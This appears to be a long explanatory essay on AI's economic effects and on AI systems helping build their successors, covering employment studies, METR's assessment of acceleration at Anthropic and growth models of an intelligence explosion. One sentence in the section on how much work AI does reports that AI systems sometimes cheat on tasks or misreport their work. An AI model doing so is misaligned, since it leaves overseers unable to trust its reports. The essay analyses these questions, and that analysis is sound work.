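Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by combining the lowest and then the highest inputs they considered plausible. Growth at the top of this range would be an exceptional boom, but the disruption would still be ordinary, and the formula cannot produce anything like an intelligence explosion. If AI could profitably do every task in the economy and reduced labour costs to zero, the formula would give a one-time gain of 57%, though that change is far too large for Hulten's theorem to be reliable.

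In a 2024 commentary for Fortune, Acemoglu named two ways he could be wrong. AI might suddenly become able to do much more than 4.6% of tasks, in which case his formula would only need a larger number. Or it might revolutionise science and lead to materials and products that nobody can imagine today. The formula does not account for that, because it counts savings on existing tasks and leaves out new ideas. He thought both outcomes unlikely, since few US companies used AI then and he expected it to spread slowly. Aghion and Bunel also left the production of ideas out of their estimate, and said that in this respect it was a lower bound.

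### What employment records show so far

Employment data provide a check on both the optimists and the pessimists. The largest recent study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They analysed records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

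The study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

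The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because young workers left or lost those jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to separate jobs in which AI mostly does the work from jobs in which it mostly assists the worker. Youth employment fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern of decline in the second. This is what the task model predicts if displacement comes before reinstatement. Base pay hardly changed, though the pay records leave out bonuses and shares.

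This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested several other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them made almost no difference. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely, but the boom had already reversed by November 2022, and the gap kept growing for more than three years after that.

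Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, fell from about 18 percentage points to 9 when the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

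The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed young workers. Between 2022 and 2024, that gap was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only about 2 in a large Census survey, where it could easily have been due to chance. Results from the two sources were close for professional, information and financial services and differed mostly for education, health and public administration. Other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

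A Danish study gives the best reason to doubt that AI is responsible. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, linked to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered eleven occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The study compares how earnings changed for people who used AI chatbots and for similar people who did not. The average difference was close to zero, and the study rules out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. An earlier version (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that users saved only about 3% of their working time on average, which helps explain why their earnings changed no more than those of non-users.

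Work inside the firms did change. About 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks in workplaces that promoted the tools, compared with 8% in other workplaces. Some of these tasks involved checking the AI's output or writing rules for its use. This is small-scale reinstatement, and it happened before any measurable displacement.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found the drop in young people's employment in exposed occupations in Denmark. But firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving it, since their hiring of young workers had changed no differently from that of other firms. If AI was eliminating entry-level jobs, the firms using it should have been the first to hire fewer young people.

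One reply is that the Danish records stop in December 2024, before much of the widening in the American data, and cover chatbots rather than agents. Another is that AI can also affect firms that do not use it. A translation agency without AI might stop hiring because its clients now use a chatbot, or because its owner expects to buy one next year. A comparison between users and non-users would miss both effects. Together, the studies make it plausible that AI has weakened entry-level hiring by an unknown amount, but they do not support the claim that it has already displaced workers on a large scale.

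The effects may be small partly because many firms have only just begun using AI. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% over the latest eight months of data. The share was below 4% when the Bureau first asked in 2023, but the question then covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so part of the later increase comes from broader wording. The survey also counts a firm that occasionally drafts an advertisement with a chatbot the same way as one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI.

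### What automation claims take for granted

The task model and the estimates built on it assume that people will keep some tasks. People could do so even if they were no better than AI at any of them. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary and still employ him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour in which she cannot operate. As long as computing power is scarce, its owners have a similar reason to use AI for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But this does not guarantee good pay. If an AI system could do the secretary's work for a dollar an hour, few employers would pay him much more than that. The assumption fails if machines can do every task for less than a person needs to live on.

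People who make ordinary claims about automation also usually expect growth to return to a normal rate. Economists distinguish a level effect, which raises output once, from a growth effect, which raises its growth rate. The accounting firm's savings have a level effect, because the firm stays more efficient but doesn't keep improving. Aghion and Bunel say that AI used to produce goods and services also has a level effect, so its boost to growth ends once the whole economy has adopted it. With their baseline numbers, the economy would end the decade about 7% more productive than without AI, and then grow as before.

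They found this pattern in earlier technologies. In the United States, productivity grew by 1.4% a year before the computer and internet boom, 2.2% a year between 1996 and 2007, and 1% a year afterwards. European growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year with electricity and then fell to 1.4%, although the last figure covers 1933 to 1938, when other things besides electricity also affected the economy.

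Electricity also shows why economists expect adjustment to take years. According to Aghion and Bunel, electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Early factories had a single central shaft that drove all the machines, so the machines had to stand close to it, and installing electric power changed little. The gains came in the 1910s, when each machine got its own small motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. Firms that use AI may also have to reorganise. Such a delay holds back the benefits, but it gives workers time to change jobs and governments time to spot problems.

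The last assumption is that governments can correct mistakes. If too many people lose their jobs, a parliament can tax those who gained, compensate those who lost and fund retraining, and if the first scheme fails, it can try another. The hiring gap in the American payroll data looks correctable, since firms could hire more beginners next year. It would be harder to correct if it lasted a generation, as in the example of the young lawyers.

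None of these assumptions rules out very large job losses. Humlum and Vestergaard report a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed at the worst point of the Great Depression. Amodei's forecast fits the task model as a case of fast displacement and slow reinstatement. It does not require AI that improves itself, and governments would still have all their usual means of helping people.

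Amodei's forecast most challenges the assumption that the economy will have time to adjust. About two in five American workers were in farming in 1900, and about one in fifty were a century later. That was a larger change than the one Amodei describes, but it was spread over a hundred years, and many farmers' children chose other work. If the change takes five years, the economy can't rely on a generation of workers retiring and their children choosing other jobs.

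So far the data are well short of Amodei's prediction. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the decline in exposed occupations took about 6 percentage points off the total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in three and a half years, and growth in other jobs offset most of that loss. His five-year period runs until 2030, so he could still be right. In April 2026, Acemoglu rejected both Amodei's and Altman's predictions of widespread automation within the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

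### Hawking and Musk on jobs

Hawking warned of an intelligence explosion, but he also made claims about automation. In the October 2015 Reddit session that included his remark about competence and malice, a reader asked him about technological unemployment. He replied that if machines produced everything people needed, the result would depend on how the wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in comfort if the machines' owners shared it, but most people could end up very poor if the owners successfully lobbied against sharing. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

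In an article for The Guardian in December 2016, Stephen Hawking wrote that automation had already destroyed many factory jobs and that AI would probably do the same to many middle-class jobs. He expected the most caring, creative and supervisory work to survive. He wanted governments to help people retrain and to support them financially while they did so.

Hawking's Guardian article makes an ordinary automation claim, in which people keep some tasks and governments can reduce the harm. His Reddit answer goes further by supposing that machines produce everything, but he still treated the danger as a political one that voters could address. In his anthill example, however, people no longer have any say, and a fairer tax system would not help.

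Musk expects even more automation and is more cheerful about it. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that eventually nobody would need a job because AI would be able to do everything, though people could still work for personal satisfaction. He predicted a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, which is a regular payment that covers everyone's essential needs.

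Musk's prediction of a universal high income leaves out the step that worried Hawking, which is distributing what the machines produce. If machines did all the work, average income could be very high while most people had nothing, because they would no longer earn wages. Somebody would have to collect part of the machines' output and hand it out every year, even if the machines' owners objected. The prediction therefore depends on people staying in control of both the machines and their owners, which Musk doubted in 2014.

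## AI systems that help build their successors

An intelligence explosion requires AI systems that are skilled at building AI systems. Good argued in 1965 that sufficiently intelligent machines would have this skill, and the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises in 2010. By late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers had begun to measure how much of this work AI already does and whether that speeds up progress.

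### From Good to Chalmers

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than people at all intellectual work, would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Much of this follows from how Good defined the machine. But the definition doesn't show that the machine's successor would be much better than the machine, or that the successor could build a much better one in turn.

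Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a typical person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
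4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified every line of his argument with the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a natural disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect people to have plenty of time to respond.

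The step from AI to AI+ depends on how engineers get to AI. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but having more children doesn't produce greater intelligence. Chalmers therefore assumed that engineers would reach AI by a method they could extend. That assumption looks safer now than it did in 2010, because companies have spent years getting better models out of the same basic method by adding computing power and improving the algorithms.

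The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers supported with what he called the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the tenth successor will be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence will level off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations there are.

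Chalmers saw that this thesis was the easiest part of his argument to attack. It could fail because returns diminish, as in the example, because intelligence has a ceiling not far above our own, or because greater intelligence does not make a system a better designer. He had no measurements to settle the question, since no machine did AI research in 2010.

### One turn of the loop

In present-day laboratories, people and AI systems share the work of building new models, whereas the machines that Good and Chalmers imagined design their successors alone. Suppose a company's newest model keeps losing track of its task during long programming jobs, and the company wants the next model to do better.

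Researchers start by studying an AI system's failures and proposing remedies, such as a new type of practice problem. AI can help them choose among the remedies. Chan and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems were more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, though only in some situations.

Somebody then has to write the practice problems, the software that marks the answers, and the changes to the training program. AI now does most of this coding at the leading companies.

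The team then tests the remedy by training small models with and without it, comparing them, and estimating whether the gain would also appear in a large model. Many ideas fail at this stage. Others look good in a small model but turn out to be useless in a large one, and these failures are expensive.

The remedies that survive go into training the full model. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A shortcut is to continue training an existing model. The model attempts thousands of problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers.

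Finally, the company tests the new model and gives it to its own researchers, who use it to look for the next set of remedies. The company doesn't have to sell the model first, and the public may not know that it exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models at Anthropic, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The dates come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

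If each training run lasted about three months, Anthropic began training each model before the previous one was ready to help, so a model may contribute little to its immediate successor and more to the one after that. The generation time (the time it takes to go once around the loop) may therefore be longer than the month or two those dates might suggest.

A new model can add to the number of researchers a company has, as well as their quality, because the company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. More efficient software would then allow more copies on the same machines. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this automated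 workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The loop through chip design is much slower than the software loop, because engineers usually need a year or more to design a new chip, a factory needs months to make it, and the company then has to install it in a data centre. The loop through production, in which AI pays for or helps to build more chip factories, is slower still, because a factory usually takes several years to build. If the software loop took three months and a hardware loop took three years, the software loop would run twelve times for each run of the hardware loop.

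### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figure is Anthropic's own count, in which the share of code written by AI, among code its staff approve for use, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

Using AI to write code has greatly changed how programmers work, but the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the research it does. An engineer might spend a morning deciding what to build, then type two sentences and get five hundred lines of code. In that case AI wrote all of the code, but the engineer made the important decision. Code also now takes so little effort to produce that people may ask for more of it than they need.

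Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. For example, if research output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would mean twice the research.

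Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the research more directly. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also calculated this measure itself, using its own models to rate the work. A model might rate work generously when it resembles what the model would have done, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

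OpenAI made a comparable claim about itself in *Research acceleration* (2026). On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) added that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

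These figures all come from companies that sell AI. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

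Two cases is a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judges may also have preferred their own way of answering the question, but nobody was better able to tell whether the agents had understood it. Chan and colleagues mention a more successful experiment, in which an automated system thought of an idea, tested it and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a major conference. Workshops usually have a lower standard than the conference's main papers.

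The failures extend beyond taste and judgement. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so people have to check their work.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says, "We are not there yet". In the broader sense, where AI does part of the work, recursive self-improvement has plainly begun, but programmers' tools have helped to build better tools for decades. The open question is whether AI now helps enough to noticeably speed up progress.

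### Whether progress has sped up

The most thorough attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, METR staff studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

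Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The research institute Epoch AI designed the original index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

Other estimates from the same few months are lower, except for one that is far higher. Two come from system cards, in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

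| What the estimate describes | Speed-up | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x | Anthropic |
| AI progress, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | Anthropic |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR) | Judgement of METR staff |
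| Employees' own work with the best internal model | about 12x | Anthropic employees, in informal polls |

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than 1.7 because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the increase doesn't mean that progress quickened between the two estimates.

The twelvefold figure is the least reliable. METR treated it as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly on Slack, the company's chat service, and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company equally. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which Joel Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks. The sixteen developers thought AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, so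 the trial is weak evidence of how useful they are now, but it is still a good reason to distrust the polls. METR's *Featured Research* includes a larger survey from early 2026, in which 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR is sceptical even of that.

The bend in the scores was not enough for METR to conclude that AI had caused it. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, they attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

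Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly as an assistant. This is compatible with an index on which Claude leads 26% of the work because the two measure different things. AI could lead many routine projects while people remain responsible for the most important ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

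Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but readers then have to trust METR, which itself says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

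There are some reasons to trust METR. It takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR has also been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that a risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe.

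It did so again in November over a later risk report. In the version published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, but by less than double. The company was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), giving a central estimate just under two and conceding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

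#### A late arrival instead of a loop

The best alternative explanation I know of does not appear in METR's summary.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied to the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. The best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

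Each company has sped up once, at a different time. If AI assistance were adding a second acceleration to the first, the industry's best scores might now be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be the same change happening later.

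The timing fits what others have found. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR also accepts part of the point, listing an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should now rise along a steeper but straight line. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper as better models are used in the work. METR says there is evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which favours the second explanation, but a few months of data aren't enough to decide between the two.

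#### Naam's doubts

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is real but weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and thought better AI might be needed just to keep progress at its current pace as improvements become harder to find. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

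Naam published this in September, before METR's report. If METR is right, at least one company has accelerated more than he allowed for. But a doubling doesn't refute his main claim, because AI assistance could double the speed of research once without increasing it further. An intelligence explosion would require the speed-up to keep growing, until years of progress took months.

Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to examine time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts had implied. Naam blames benchmark design. A computer has to be able to mark the answers, so benchmarks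 favour neat tasks over the messy ones that fill a working day. METR has seen the same problem in one popular benchmark, where its staff found that human maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests.

Naam and METR may therefore both be right. METR studied well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam studied messy, everyday work at OpenAI and Google. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company had not released enough detail. Repeating his measurements at Anthropic would do more to settle the disagreement than another benchmark.

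Mowshowitz is much more alarmed. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. METR's staff saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though they were not confident. Todd's projection relies on a short data series that Anthropic's own models helped produce. It also assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first quarter of tasks, although people usually automate the easy ones first.

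### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics reject the argument on conceptual rather than empirical grounds. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that a machine could increase in itself. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings. For example, a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not cope well on the sea floor. He also thought that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in language, books, tools and other people, so improving one brain would not increase that ability very much.

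This is a sound objection to Good's definition, which requires a machine that is better at everything. Like Riemer and Peter's similar point, it is a weaker objection to the loop, which requires only skill at AI research.

Chalmers had already allowed for this reply. In part of his paper, he dropped the word "intelligence" and required only some capacity that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create a system with more still. An AI system in a laboratory also has the company's code, past experiments and computers, along with thousands of copies of itself. Together, these look quite like the surroundings that Chollet said intelligence needs.

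But AI research also takes several skills, including writing code, choosing questions, designing experiments and noticing when a result is too good to be true. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents managed the engineering but produced research that the original authors rejected. If AI gets better at code much faster than at judgement, people will still have to supply the judgement, and this will limit how quickly AI systems can help build their successors.

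To get from a self-amplifying skill to superintelligence, Chalmers had to assume that other abilities rise along with it. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect uneven progress. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, while advances in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An AI system that excels at AI research could be asked to build an AI biologist, but someone would still have to run the experiments that the biologist learns from.

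## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

A feedback loop between AI systems and AI research does not guarantee that progress will speed up. Each new system adds to the research effort but uses up some of the easier improvements, so the next ones may take more work to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the effort, progress slows even when AI does all the research.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain takes. If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows to two thirds of its former speed.

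Bostrom expected progress to speed up once the system supplied most of the effort, because each improvement would then increase the effort going into the next one. He also argued that recalcitrance might be low at that stage. But the ratio of effort to recalcitrance is not enough to make a prediction, since anyone can explain slow progress after the fact by saying that recalcitrance was high. To make a prediction, one has to specify how both change as the AI improves. Most researchers who try to do this borrow an equation from the economics of innovation.

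### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how a whole economy accumulates ideas. When researchers apply it to AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally able AI system. L is the amount of research labour. In the form that Ord uses, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

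The left side is how fast A rises, and δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The outcome depends on the two exponents, λ and β.

λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, because they repeat one another's experiments or get in one another's way. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

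β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call the fishing-out effect. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate and the right side into δ · L^λ / A^β. For a team of fixed size, a β of 1 means that the growth rate halves every time A doubles. With a β of 0.5, A has to quadruple before the growth rate halves. A fixed team slows down whenever β is above zero.

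Jones concluded that technology could keep growing exponentially only because the number of people looking for ideas was growing exponentially too. AI changes this if it can do the looking. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of computers, C, and AI does all of its research. The company's research labour is then L = C · A, because software that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

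dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C are constant, how the growth rate changes as A rises depends on the exponent of A, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and if p is below 1, the growth rate falls. p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the extra difficulty of the remaining problems.

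The table compares three companies in which AI does all the research. Each starts with A = 1 and a growth rate of 100% a year, compounding continuously.

| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent p | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Years for A to go from 1 to 2 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Years from 2 to 4 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Years from 4 to 8 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.66 |
| Yearly growth rate when A = 8 | 283% | 100% | 35% |

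With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is the time in years. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 2, although nobody expects a real quantity to follow it that far.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², and each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. After ten years A has reached 36, but its growth rate has dropped to 17% a year. "Fading" can be a misleading word for this, because only the percentage growth rate falls. A still gains more each year than it did the year before, and a 36-fold improvement in a decade would be remarkable in almost any other industry.

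#### Two numbers with one threshold

Most researchers state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. This ratio is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so r and p cross 1 together, but they are different quantities. In the first column of the table, r is 2 and p is 1.5, while in the last column both are 0.5. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that I call p, so his r of 1.5 and another researcher's r of 2 could describe the same process.

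In the long run, the ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the researchers eventually makes the software four times as efficient, so an automated company can run four times as many researchers, and the next round is bigger. If r is 0.5, doubling the researchers makes the software only 41% more efficient. The company then gets 41% more researchers, who make the software another 19% more efficient, and so on until the effect dies away.

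But r doesn't determine how fast this happens. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is 2 again, but with the same starting growth the curve takes ten years to blow up instead of two.

The equation also describes AI researchers becoming more numerous but not smarter, although most people would consider growing intelligence essential to an intelligence explosion. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion". He treats the result as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter if that helped more. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. However, measuring intelligence instead of efficiency could also lower r, because intelligence may have risen much more slowly for the same amount of research.

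### Estimates of r

That last argument comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which is also the source of the most widely used estimates of r. They measured progress using existing estimates of how fast AI software had become more efficient, and research effort by counting the papers published each year in the relevant field. They then fitted Jones's equation to these data with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values.

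They did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so r could easily be below 1 there.

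Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. The data on progress are no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume steady improvement.

They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and spending between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They guessed that computing power made up two thirds of research costs. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, such as at universities.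 Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

The two methods thus give values of r for language models on opposite sides of 1. I would not put much weight on either estimate, and together they don't justify certainty about whether diminishing returns will stop an explosion.

#### How fast the speed-up could be

Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to work out how quickly progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

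The λ of 1.40 is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas λ is supposed to measure how much researchers get in one another's way. Economists normally assume it is at most 1. The estimate may just reflect noisy data. But if λ is lowered to 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, which hardly changes the conclusion.

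It depends much more on r staying above 1 and on nothing else running short. The most obvious possible shortage is computing power. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the number of AI researchers grows while the computing power available for experiments does not, r could fall to a third of its estimated value, which would put all their estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

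The equation may also fail at such speeds. Jones wrote it for economies in which both the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill therefore think further statistical work on old data has little left to offer and experiments would be more useful. For instance, a laboratory could randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and measure how much each achieves.

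### How strong the loop is now

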